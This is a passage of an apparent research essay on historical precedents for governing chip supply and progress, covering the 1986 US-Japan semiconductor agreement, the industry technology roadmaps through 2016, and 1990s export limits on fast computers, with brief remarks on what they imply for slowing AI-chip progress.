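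MITI had no legal power to cut anyone's output. Instead, according to GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a panel report on a European complaint about the agreement, the ministry surveyed makers and large users of chips every quarter, published a forecast of supply and demand, and urged firms to keep production roughly in line with it. In January 1987 it also lowered the value above which a shipment needed an export licence, from ¥1 million to ¥50,000. Applications nearly doubled, and approval could take from a couple of weeks to several months. Japan maintained that it never refused a licence because of the price, but Irwin suggests that firms which ignored the ministry's advice could run into unexpected delays.

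At first many firms evaded the controls. Traders bought chips cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car trunk reportedly held about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip. In February 1987 MITI asked for a 10% cut in output, but the US government had already lost patience. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), President Reagan blamed Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement, and in April the United States put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on about $135 million of these goods were a response to cheap chip sales in other countries, and the rest were a response to slow progress in opening Japan's market to foreign chips.

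The tariffs targeted companies such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, which made both the chips and the other goods. The tariffs gave MITI the leverage it had lacked, and Irwin mentions reports that some of its officials were secretly pleased. Firms began to follow the guidance, prices outside the United States rose, and by November 1987 Washington had lifted the tariffs imposed over those prices.

### The shortage of 1988

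Computer sales recovered in late 1987, and by early 1988 American and European buyers could not get enough DRAM. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, roughly quadrupled within months. Buyers got most chips under long-term contracts, where prices rose less. Irwin gives the price of a 256K chip as about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988, an increase of 59%. If the price had fallen by 30% a year, the long-run average for memory, it would have been about $1.10 by the end of 1988, roughly a third of the actual price.

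The agreement can't be credited with all of that, and neither Flamm nor Irwin estimates its share. Flamm thinks any combination of three factors could explain the shortage. Chipmakers may have underestimated demand and had trouble raising the proportion of working chips. MITI's guidance may have kept output and investment too low. The firms may also have used their dominance to exploit buyers.

Contract prices in 1988 were well above the price floors, so the floors were not keeping prices high. MITI's limits on output also mattered little by then, because factories were running close to capacity. If the governments caused the shortage, it was probably through the 1987 guidance on investment, which would have left too few production lines when demand came back. Demand alone can also raise prices sharply. AEI's *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* reports that memory prices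 rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, as technology companies bought up supply for AI, with no price agreement between governments.

The agreement also set price floors for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off, but their price did not jump. American firms had never left that market, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of it. So a price floor alone was not enough to produce a shortage. It seems that one country's firms also had to make most of the supply.

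By 1989 the case for collusion was stronger. Demand weakened and factories had spare capacity, yet DRAM prices stayed above the floors. In September Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi each reported cutting production by about 10%. When Flamm asked a Japanese executive why the company didn't lower its prices to sell more, the executive said a rival would cut its prices too. Flamm also interviewed someone who had attended meetings where managers from the big firms discussed one another's output and capacity, with identical computer printouts in front of them and no government officials present.

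### Who gained

The Japanese chipmakers restrained by the agreement did very well, earning about $1.2 billion on 1M chips in 1988 alone, according to market analysts. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) argues that the price floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones, because it guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90% of them Japanese, and raised costs for computer makers everywhere except Japan. Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, cited by Irwin, roughly estimate that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign producers gained $835 million, or about 70% of that sum, and American producers gained $260 million.

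Among American firms, the gains in DRAM went mainly to the two that had stayed in the business. One of them, Micron, increased its sales sixfold between 1986 and 1988. The firms that had left did not return. A group of companies planned a joint DRAM venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990, partly because large buyers such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips.

The new competition came from South Korea instead. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai were not party to the agreement, so they could sell at the higher prices without limiting their output. Flamm's production data show how the shares changed:

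| Share of world output, 1986 → 1989 | Japan | United States | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64K DRAM | 67% → 21% | 19% → 34% | 10% → 45% |
| 256K DRAM | 82% → 62% | 15% → 25% | 2% → 10% |
| 1M DRAM | 99% → 60% | 1% → 21% | 0% → 15% |

The agreement was only partly responsible for this. The first firms to make a new chip start with nearly the whole market and lose share as others enter, and by 1989 the Japanese firms were phasing out the old 64K chip. But high prices made entry easier to finance, and Irwin concludes that they sped it up. By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Today Samsung, SK Hynix (which grew out of Hyundai's chip business) and Micron make over 95% of the world's DRAM.

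### Did the technology slow down, or only the price cuts?

If the agreement had slowed the technology, new generations of chips should have arrived late and production costs should have stopped falling. If it only affected prices, new chips should have arrived on time and chipmakers' profit margins should have widened.

The dates mostly fit the second account. By Irwin's chronology, a new generation of DRAM appeared every three years from 1970 to 1985. The 4M chip followed four years later, in 1989, and the 16M chip two years after that, so the two generations together took six years, the same as at the old pace. The extra year before the 4M chip may not mean much, since Flamm's data show some production of the 1M chip as early as 1984.

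Margins are harder to observe, because nobody has published DRAM makers' true costs. But the price floors tracked the costs that Japanese firms reported, so the gap between the market price and the floor gives a rough measure of margins. For most of the period from late 1987 to early 1990, the American contract price of a 1M chip was above the highest estimated floor for any Japanese firm, so buyers were paying for scarcity rather than for higher production costs.

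Lower output could still have slowed progress in production by giving firms less practice. By the industry's rule of thumb, cutting a chip's output by 10% over its whole life would raise its unit cost by about 5%, less than the price usually falls in two months. Keeping the price of an old chip high can even speed the move to a new one. In late 1985, after Japanese makers had pushed up the price of 64K chips, computer makers switched to 256K chips sooner.

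The agreement probably set back price-performance for a few years without changing the rate at which density improved. Buyers got less memory for a dollar at the end of 1988 than two years earlier. But neither government tried to restrict research, and the extra profits may have helped pay for more of it. The episode is therefore good evidence that governments can restrict the supply of chips, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could slow improvements in the chips themselves.

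### Why it worked, and why it ended

MITI had few firms to deal with. In 1986 the five largest Japanese producers made 77% of the world's 256K chips and 93% of its 1M chips. But the firms had struggled to limit output without the ministry. When NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu froze their output of 64K chips in 1981, Oki and Mitsubishi raised theirs and the attempt failed. Flamm finds that before 1986 such limits succeeded only after officials or politicians intervened.

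It also helped that restraint was profitable. Once all the big makers cut production together, each could earn more from fewer chips, so they had a reason to continue after the government withdrew. A cap on AI chips might win over chipmakers in the same way, but AI developers would pay the higher prices and would probably fight it.

Chip buyers fought the agreement. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem set up a lobby group for computer makers, whose industry had more than twice the sales of the American chip industry. The two industries agreed on a joint position in 1990, and the new agreement of 1991 dropped the price floors.

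Foreign governments had already weakened MITI's part of the system. In 1988 the GATT panel upheld the European complaint about Japan's controls on exports to other countries, but not its complaint about access to the Japanese market. According to the news service SUNS (1988), the panel objected to MITI's requests that companies not export below cost, its monitoring of prices and costs, and its use of forecasts to steer production. Japan had formally given up production controls in November 1987, and *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that the country then agreed to collect export prices only after the chips had been shipped abroad.

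The United States could have tried to bring the Korean firms into a similar agreement. When Micron accused them of dumping in 1992, South Korea offered a deal modelled on the Japanese one, with monitoring of its export prices. Micron opposed the deal because it expected high duties to protect it better, and the Commerce Department did not pursue it. The department had first put Samsung's dumping margin at 87%, but lowered it to 0.74% after seeing the company's actual costs.

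## The committees that coordinated the pace of chip progress, 1988–2016

In 1988, two years after the trade agreement with Japan, the US Congress set up a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors. It may be the closest thing yet to a government committee on the pace of Moore's law, although its members wanted chips to improve faster. The committee closed in 1992 and left the work to the American chipmakers' trade association, which published timetables for chip progress until 2016, at first alone and later with associations abroad.

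### A government plan to go faster

In the act that founded the committee, now in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor research and development*, Congress declared that secure domestic sources of advanced chips were highly desirable and that modern weapons depended on them. Spencer and Seidel write in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the committee consisted of industry and government leaders charged with devising a national strategy. Its recommendations brought more public money for research, mainly from the Defense Department, but the committee was only advisory and could not tell any company what to build.

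In April 1991 the committee and the White House science office invited nearly 100 people from chipmakers, equipment makers, universities and government to a workshop in North Carolina. They discussed whether American firms could make chips with 120-nanometre features by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. The sample product was a 1-gigabit SRAM, a fast type of memory chip. The resulting plan, MicroTech 2000, scheduled 350-nanometre features for 1993, 250 for 1996, 180 for 1998 and 120 for 2000.

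Chipmakers generally believed that the official committee's MicroTech 2000 plan was technically possible, but they questioned whether it would pay. The committee was about to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association to carry out the plan, and the association put Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, in charge of a technology committee. In November 1992 Moore led a meeting of about 200 people in Texas, who wrote a 15-year roadmap. In it, the firms that would have to meet the schedule set 2004 as the date for 120-nanometre chips, four years later than in MicroTech 2000.

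The government could also influence the industry more directly through SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers founded in 1987 to help them catch up with Japan in manufacturing. Flamm puts its budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. SEMATECH drew up the industry's first roadmaps after about 30 workshops on subjects from lithography to cleaning, and it helped organise the 1992 meeting. At first it admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away NEC of Japan, which had a factory in the United States.

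### How a roadmap works

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, measuring instruments and wiring materials, all at about the same time. By the 1990s most of these came from separate companies. A supplier that finished three years early would have no customers, and one that finished late would hold up everyone else. Only the largest chipmakers tried to coordinate all of this themselves, and it was expensive.

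A roadmap gives all these companies the same dates. Garcia, of Sandia National Laboratories, describes it as a plan that sets out an industry's shared performance targets, the technologies that might meet them and a common path for research. The chip industry's version worked roughly like this:

1. A coordinating group set headline targets for each of the next five generations, such as the size of the smallest features and the number of bits on a memory chip.
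2. Working groups of specialists (eleven in 1992, eight in 1994) worked out what each technology would have to achieve. The 1992 groups even had a cost budget, with 35% of the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon for lithography and 25% for wiring and etching.
3. The groups marked how close each requirement was to a solution.
4. Suppliers, universities and government agencies used the results to decide what to work on, and chipmakers used them to plan their next factories.

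The third step was probably the most useful. In the tables of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005), a white cell means manufacturers already have a solution and are refining it, yellow means they know of one that needs more development, and red means nobody knows of one. Engineers called the red area the "Red Brick Wall". Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* traces one such wall, for the area a DRAM chip needs to store one bit. In 2001 the wall was 12 years away. By 2007 researchers had found a solution that used a radically different transistor, and by 2013 manufacturers were past the wall. Identifying the problem early mattered because breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to reach mass production.

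All this cost only about $1 million a year in the mid-1990s, by Spencer and Seidel's estimate, though that presumably leaves out most of the participants' time. In 1998 the American association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). By 2005 it had 1,288 contributors from the five regions, just over half of them from chipmakers.

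But nobody had to follow the roadmap. The 2005 edition includes a warning that taking part does not commit a company to meeting any target, and Kyu points out that no person or organisation was responsible for carrying out the plan. The roadmap also did not coordinate factory construction. At a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, an economist asked why not, and George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association answered that firms had so far competed partly on manufacturing. So the roadmap groups had less influence over output than Japan's trade ministry had in 1987.

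### The 1994 targets and what firms shipped

When the association revised its roadmap in 1994, the organisers assumed that the number of components on a chip would continue to quadruple every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that the group did not agree on any "expectation or algorithm for slowing", so the organisers kept the old rate.

This was a disagreement about forecasts. The doubters thought progress might become too difficult, and nobody seems to have argued that it should slow down. The participants settled on the old trend because it was the one number everybody already had. A group that wanted slower progress would have needed to offer another number that was just as easy to agree on.

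The dates for feature sizes turned out to be much too cautious:

| Smallest features | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | 1994 roadmap | Intel processors | Leading DRAM chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 | – |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 | 2000 |
| 130 nm | 2000 (for 120 nm) | 2004 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 100 nm | – | 2007 | 2004 (90 nm) | 2004 (90 nm) |

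The Intel dates come from Kyu. The DRAM dates follow from industry surveys, cited by the Semiconductor Industry Association, that found a two-year cycle from 1998 to 2004. Other sources put some of these generations about a year earlier. The 1994 roadmap scheduled the three generations after 250 nanometres over nine years, and the industry took six. By 2001 Intel was close to the MicroTech 2000 schedule, which the industry had thought too expensive ten years earlier.

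The industry fell short on other measures. The 1994 roadmap called for a 1-gigabit DRAM chip in 2001 and a 4-gigabit one in 2004. The data in Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, run to 2004 and include no chip larger than 1 gigabit. The 1992 roadmap projected that processors would grow from 250 to 1,250 square millimetres by 2007, but Intel's desktop processors stayed about the same size. Kyu estimates that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or grew 41% a year, while the target of quadrupling every three years required 59%.

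These two errors are related. Quadrupling the bits with each generation kept making memory chips larger, until this became uneconomic. Many firms therefore moved to finer features sooner to keep their chips small, and the roadmap groups revised their tables afterwards.

### Did the roadmap set the pace or record it?

People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Flamm argues that through the 1980s, companies planned around the Moore's law timetable because they believed all their competitors would keep to it. That pace may not have been the most profitable for any of them, but a firm that fell behind would have lost its customers. The roadmap then turned this informal expectation into a formal schedule. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan that emphasised shortening the time between generations, and the announcement alone may have convinced suppliers that a faster cycle was coming.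 The Semiconductor Industry Association conceded in 2005 that the self-fulfilling view was valid "to a certain extent", since companies measured themselves against the targets.

The history of the 130-nanometre generation suggests that the roadmap followed the industry's pace rather than setting it. The 1994 edition scheduled the generation for 2004, the 1997 edition moved it to 2003, and the 1999 edition, which the Japanese industry association JEITA published in translation, moved it to 2002. Firms introduced it in 2001. If the roadmap had been setting the pace, the chips should have arrived roughly on the date in the current edition.

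Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, told the National Academies symposium that the two-year cycle was "purely competitive". He thought the roadmap might have helped a little by putting "a stake in the ground" for firms to try to pass. Engineers also could not develop a new generation in much less than two years.

The roadmap also followed events when progress was slower than planned. In 2001 the working groups expected a DRAM chip in 2005 to need 0.038 square micrometres per bit. By the 2005 edition they had raised that figure to 0.051, about a third more. They set more ambitious targets in 2007 and 2009, and later had to relax them again.

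The history of Moore's law is also evidence against calling it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The first industry-wide roadmap appeared 27 years after the law, which for much of that time was too vague for anyone to use as a plan. When Moore revised the rate in 1975, the accompanying graph left out chips from 1965 to 1968 because none of them came near the limit of what was possible, and this made the trend look smoother than it had been. People began calling the familiar pace of the 1980s and 1990s "Moore's law" only after it was under way.

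On this view, foreign competition made the pace regular. Around 1980 most American firms attempted ambitious new designs for the 64K memory chip and ran late. In earlier years so many delays would probably have postponed the whole generation, since few other firms could have made enough chips. But Japanese firms, which had only improved their 16K designs, reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans and took control of it. After that, every chipmaker knew that a delay could lose it the market.

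I think competition explains more of the pace of chip progress than the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the two explanations are compatible. A firm could use the expected pace to judge how fast its rivals were likely to move, and it lost customers to them if it was slower. The roadmap probably helped mainly by getting suppliers to have their machines ready when chipmakers wanted to speed up. Kyu began with the hypothesis that the roadmaps played a significant role, but concludes that cause and effect remain difficult to demonstrate.

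### What the prices show

If the change from three-year to two-year nodes was a real acceleration, chip costs should have fallen faster. Flamm calculated that the cost of a component falls by 30% a year when each generation takes three years and engineers improve chip designs at the historical rate. It falls by 41% a year when each generation takes two years, with the same design improvement per generation.

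Actual prices fell much faster than that in the late 1990s. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 64% a year for DRAM and 62% for Intel's processors. On a logarithmic scale, the faster introduction of new nodes accounts for only a little more than a quarter of the acceleration from the earlier rate of 30% a year. Flamm attributes much of the rest to temporary causes, such as stronger competition and shorter product lives.

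Even this may overstate the effect of the faster nodes on memory. In the 2004 presentation, Flamm re-examined the data on DRAM, the industry's pacing product for decades, and found no acceleration in density. Bits per area of silicon grew by 37% a year from 1996 to 1999, compared with 42% a year from 1976 to 1994. Flamm was unsure whether the data included the most advanced manufacturers. Intel's processors, however, did fit a two-year cycle.

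By the same rough calculation, if a committee lengthened the cycle from two years back to three and kept it there for ten years, a component would end up costing more than five times as much as it otherwise would.

### The slowdown that kept receding

The roadmap groups wrote slower schedules several times. The 1999 edition called for a return to three years between nodes, but chipmakers ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre node only two years after the previous one. The 2000 edition postponed the return until after 2005. In July 2005, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), the working groups proposed returning nearly all critical dimensions to the three-year pace after 2010.

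These schedules were mostly predictions that the engineering would get harder, though Flamm suspected they also reflected some nostalgia for the old pace. They show that a slower timetable has little effect by itself, even when the industry's own experts write it with help from hundreds of companies. They are not a fair test of a deliberate slowdown, because nobody tried to make firms comply.

By 2005 it was also becoming unclear what the timetable measured. Memory chips and processors were shrinking at different rates, and companies were announcing "node acceleration" by their own criteria. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2005 roadmap therefore dropped the term "technology node," but companies kept using it. A regulator who limited chips by node would face the same problem, because a manufacturer can rename a process more easily than redesign it, so the rule would have to specify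 something an inspector could measure.

Progress eventually slowed, and Intel took three years to move from 22 nanometres in 2012 to 14 in 2015. The last edition of the ITRS, dated 2015, came out in 2016. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published its first report in 2017, when the red wall for DRAM, the point beyond which no manufacturing solutions were known, was only four years away. With so few companies left at the leading edge, there was probably also less to coordinate through an industry-wide timetable.

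### Why slowing down would be harder

Competition largely enforces a timetable for faster progress, so nobody has to inspect factories or fine chipmakers for being late. If everything needed for 180-nanometre chips is scheduled to be ready in 1999, a chipmaker that believes the schedule will want to be ready then too, because otherwise its competitors will have better chips.

A timetable for slower progress would instead give each firm an incentive to move early. If all other firms wait three years, a firm that moves after two will be the only one selling the best chips for a year, and it can use the schedule to work out how early it has to be. The fact that chipmakers kept up with a fast schedule is therefore weak evidence that they would keep to a slow one.

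Flamm's account suggests that a committee may still be able to slow chip progress. If firms kept the pace mainly because they expected their rivals to, some might have preferred to slow down as long as everyone else did too. This is plausible because the cost of a fab was rising so fast. But each firm would need to be sure that the others would slow down, and the roadmap groups could neither check what a company was doing in its laboratories nor punish it for breaking an agreement.

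Agreeing to slow down would also have put the firms in legal trouble. A 1984 law partially exempted American firms from antitrust rules for joint research. A court would weigh the benefits of the cooperation against the harm, and the firms would not face triple damages. An agreement to hold back better products would look much more like an ordinary cartel. Flamm was already warning that governments might have to watch the line between cooperation and collusion, because a roadmap can be used to slow an industry as well as to speed it up. So the firms could not safely arrange a slowdown among themselves, and a government would have to authorise and enforce it.

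Cutting off public money would not have achieved much. The federal share of SEMATECH's budget was about $100 million a year. Chipmakers spend about 15% of their sales on research and development, which on sales of $135 billion in 1995 comes to some $20 billion, so the government was paying for about half a percent of the total through SEMATECH. When its contribution ended in 1996, the industry was moving to two-year nodes, and it carried on. (Public funding of university research matters more in the long run, because many of the solutions to red-wall problems start there.)

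The equipment suppliers may be a better target, because chipmakers can ignore a roadmap but can't use machines that nobody has built. In the 1990s, suppliers relied on the roadmap's dates to develop machines for 300-millimetre silicon wafers, which were to replace the 200-millimetre ones. Chipmakers switched later than planned, and the suppliers had to bear the cost of machines that nobody wanted yet. In 2005 the roadmap set 2012 as the year for the next size, 450 millimetres, but the industry never made that move.

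Because only one company sells EUV machines, a committee would have more leverage today than in the 1990s, when chipmakers could choose between several makers of leading-edge lithography machines. If that company delivered its next model three years late, no chipmaker could get ahead by ordering it early, and chipmakers would be much less tempted to cheat on a slower schedule. But the committee would have to control the company's deliveries, not just publish a date for them.

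## Export limits on fast computers in the 1990s

Governments have controlled deliveries of computing hardware before, though they restricted finished computers rather than lithography machines. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its satellites. The committee met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods, and could stop a member from exporting them. Its members wanted fast computers for themselves, and they aimed to delay the Soviet bloc's access to them, not to slow computing down.

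Export limits were fairly easy to enforce on the fastest machines. A supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, and the manufacturer's engineers installed and serviced it, so they could see where it was and what the buyer did with it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found few cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. Some other machines did reach hostile countries. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions a 1983 diversion of VAX computers that helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers.

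The allies did not all want the same limits. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States kept Britain committed to CoCom in the 1970s by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. Factories in many countries later made personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department gave up restricting exports of the first wave, including the IBM PC-XT.

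### From a list of names to a number

By the early 1980s Japanese firms were also making supercomputers, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they listed the ten or so fastest models and added any new computer that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimals) per second. As the industry changed, the list became hard to maintain, and in 1991 the two governments replaced it with a numerical limit.

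The export limits were set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, a unit CoCom had adopted in 1990. Officials calculated a computer's rating from how many operations each processor could complete in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled, with a discount when several processors worked together. For example, one 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon chip rated 1,283 MTOPS, and a computer with eight of them rated 8,983, seven times as much. Because nobody had to run a test program, the measure was easy to use, but two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in how well they did a particular job.

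CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists, but members cannot overturn each other's licensing decisions. The thresholds of the later 1990s were therefore largely American policy.

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Sellers needed no licence for tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe, Japan and other close allies. For tier 2, which included South America and much of Southeast Asia, they needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Buyers in tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could get practically nothing.

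McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace most of the limits that followed:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Applied to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1991 | 195 | supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | the same |
| October 1995 | 7,000 (military buyers: 2,000) | tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers: 6,500) | tier 3 |
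| February 2000 | 20,000 | civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | tier 3 |

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", which count trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. The United States adopted the new unit in 2006.

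Between June 1991 and January 2002 the limit went through almost ten doublings, one about every 13 months. Ordinary computers seem to have improved more slowly. The fastest chips for personal computers rated about 1,700 to 2,500 MTOPS in late 1999, and most new desktops rated 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004, which implies a doubling every two years or slightly more. (The periods only partly overlap, and chips may have improved faster in the early 1990s.)

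The limit rose faster because it followed servers, which were getting more processors as well as faster ones. The civilian limit of July 1999 was about the rating of a server with eight Pentium III Xeon chips, at 1,750 MTOPS each. The limit of January 2002 was meant to exempt servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips, at 6,500 MTOPS each. The later server had four times as many chips, each 3.7 times as fast, so about half of the increase on a logarithmic scale came from adding chips.

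### A Macintosh over the limit

In the autumn of 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer "classified as a weapon by the US government" and described Pentium PCs as harmless. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the commercial.

In *Export Controls* (1999), Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), listed the ratings of that year's chips. The slowest G4 rated 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon, a chip for ordinary PCs, rated 2,130. Both exceeded the 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3. The fastest Pentium III, at 1,710, was only about 15% below it.

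The commercial was exaggerated, since civilian buyers in tier 3 countries could by then buy computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. But a law Congress passed in 1997 required sellers to notify the government of every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and give officials ten days to object. Officials also had to inspect the computer on site after delivery. These rules were reasonable for million-dollar servers but hardly practical for computers sold in shops.

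President Clinton had already announced in July that the notification threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the same law required six months' notice to Congress. As a result, Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January, according to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). The delay did little for national security, because specialised machines were no longer the only ones that could reach 2,000 MTOPS.

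### Where a limit makes sense

*Building on the Basics* offers a way to tell whether any limit on fast computers is worth having. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart start from three conditions that held during most of the Cold War:

1. Some dangerous uses require a fast computer.
2. A hostile country has the other skills it needs to carry them out.
3. Governments can control who gets computers that fast.

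From these they derive a range for the limit:

fastest computer that officials cannot control < limit < slowest computer that will do for the dangerous use

The lower bound depends on both how fast computers are and how easily they can be controlled. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers, old enough to have a second-hand market, or if thousands are in use. The Silicon Graphics Challenge series met most of these descriptions. Several thousand were in use by 1995, and a buyer could buy a modest version and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. Goodman and colleagues judged that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

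For the upper bound, they asked people who ran military programs for the slowest computer that could do their work. Export limits could no longer prevent many military uses. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and a country could build a simple first nuclear weapon without a supercomputer. But one group of uses, including the development of some acoustic sensors, needed at least around 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including detailed weather forecasts for military operations, needed at least around 10,000. So the workable range for a limit in 1995 was roughly 4,000 to 7,000 MTOPS.

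The government put its limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 at the top of this range. Its 2,000 limit for military buyers was well below the level the study considered enforceable, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen it. The limit still has some merit, because refusing to sell directly to a weapons laboratory makes the laboratory spend some time and effort, even if it can get the same computer through a middleman.

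### When the bounds cross

The lower bound rises every time ordinary computers improve. The minimum for any particular use stays where it is or falls, because programmers find better methods. So for each use the two bounds eventually meet, and the time this takes is roughly:

years left = years per doubling of the lower bound × log₂(upper bound ÷ lower bound)

In the study's forecasts, the lower bound doubled about every 2.3 years. Starting from 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995, it would reach 7,000 in about 1.7 years. One kind of sonar processing then in development needed at least 120,000 MTOPS, nearly 30 times the lower bound, but the lower bound would reach that level in only about 11 years. Because the growth is exponential, a use that needs twice as much computing power stays controllable for only about 2.3 years longer. The forecast also proved too slow. The government lifted export limits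 on computers of 190,000 MTOPS after less than seven years, although it may have acted too quickly.

Once the bounds have crossed, no limit can both deny the dangerous use and be enforced. Denying the use requires a limit so low that officials must track computers sold by thousands of shops and dealers, while a limit high enough to enforce lets everyone buy a computer powerful enough for that use. The study recommends no longer using such an application to justify the policy, and raising the limit to a level that still restricts applications needing more power.

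This can go on for a long time, because people keep finding new uses for faster computers. The policy then stays in place by giving up on preventing the uses it was meant to prevent. By 1995 it had largely given up on nuclear weapons and codebreaking, the two classic reasons for controlling supercomputers.

The range can also disappear from the top if the fastest computers are just large collections of parts that anyone can buy, because then no machine is much easier to control than its components. The study anticipated this and recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year.

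### Clusters and the auditors

Users were already building clusters by connecting ordinary computers over a network and dividing a problem among them. Clusters worked well when each computer could do its share with little communication, as in processing separate images. They did badly on problems such as weather forecasting, where neighbouring parts of the calculation constantly exchange results, because ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse at this than the links inside a supercomputer. Still, about two thirds of the military research programs in the study could run adequately on clusters.

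GAO called the whole system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000), mainly because of clusters. People had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 that had just come into force. GAO also found that MTOPS had become a poor measure, since it depended too heavily on a chip's clock rate and ignored factors such as how fast a computer could fetch data from memory. A computer's actual performance could differ by a factor of two from what its rating implied.

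Two years later GAO criticised the government for loosening the limit too much. To justify a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, the White House had named ten companies that would soon be selling servers of about that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was selling such servers by May 2002. The Commerce Department had relied largely on information from the industry, which wanted the change. The auditors added that the new limit would give countries of concern computers they had struggled to build.

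These criticisms seem to conflict, because if clusters had made the limits pointless, raising them could hardly do much harm. Government departments also disagreed. The State Department thought clusters had made control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was no match for a single fast computer. The conflict arises partly because a computer's theoretical rating is a poor measure of the useful work it can do. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, since without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. A country with a 70,000-MTOPS cluster could therefore still benefit from buying a supercomputer with a lower rating.

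GAO's most important criticism is of the word "uncontrollable". The 1998 report notes that the Stanford study never calculated what control would cost, and that the study's estimate of how many computers are too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Tier 3 countries also could not easily buy elsewhere, because American firms dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain, home to the main competitors, restricted exports in similar ways. So the lower bound was partly a judgement about how much trouble governments and companies would put up with. A government that spent more on tracking could probably have enforced a lower limit, at least for a while.

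Enforcement was weak. In the mid-1990s a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. China allowed no inspections of delivered computers until 1998, and by January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Even when an inspection succeeded, officials could confirm only that a computer was where it was supposed to be and couldn't tell what its owner used it for.

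### Failure or delay?

If the aim was to keep fast computers from hostile countries permanently, the policy failed. But Goodman and colleagues argue that controls also succeed when they make an adversary pay more, wait longer and settle for worse equipment. By that standard the policy did better, especially before about 1990.

The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, had a peak speed of 94 million floating-point operations per second. The Cray-1, an American machine from the 1970s, had reached 160 million. It is hard to know how much of this gap CoCom caused, because the Soviet chip industry was weak for other reasons too.

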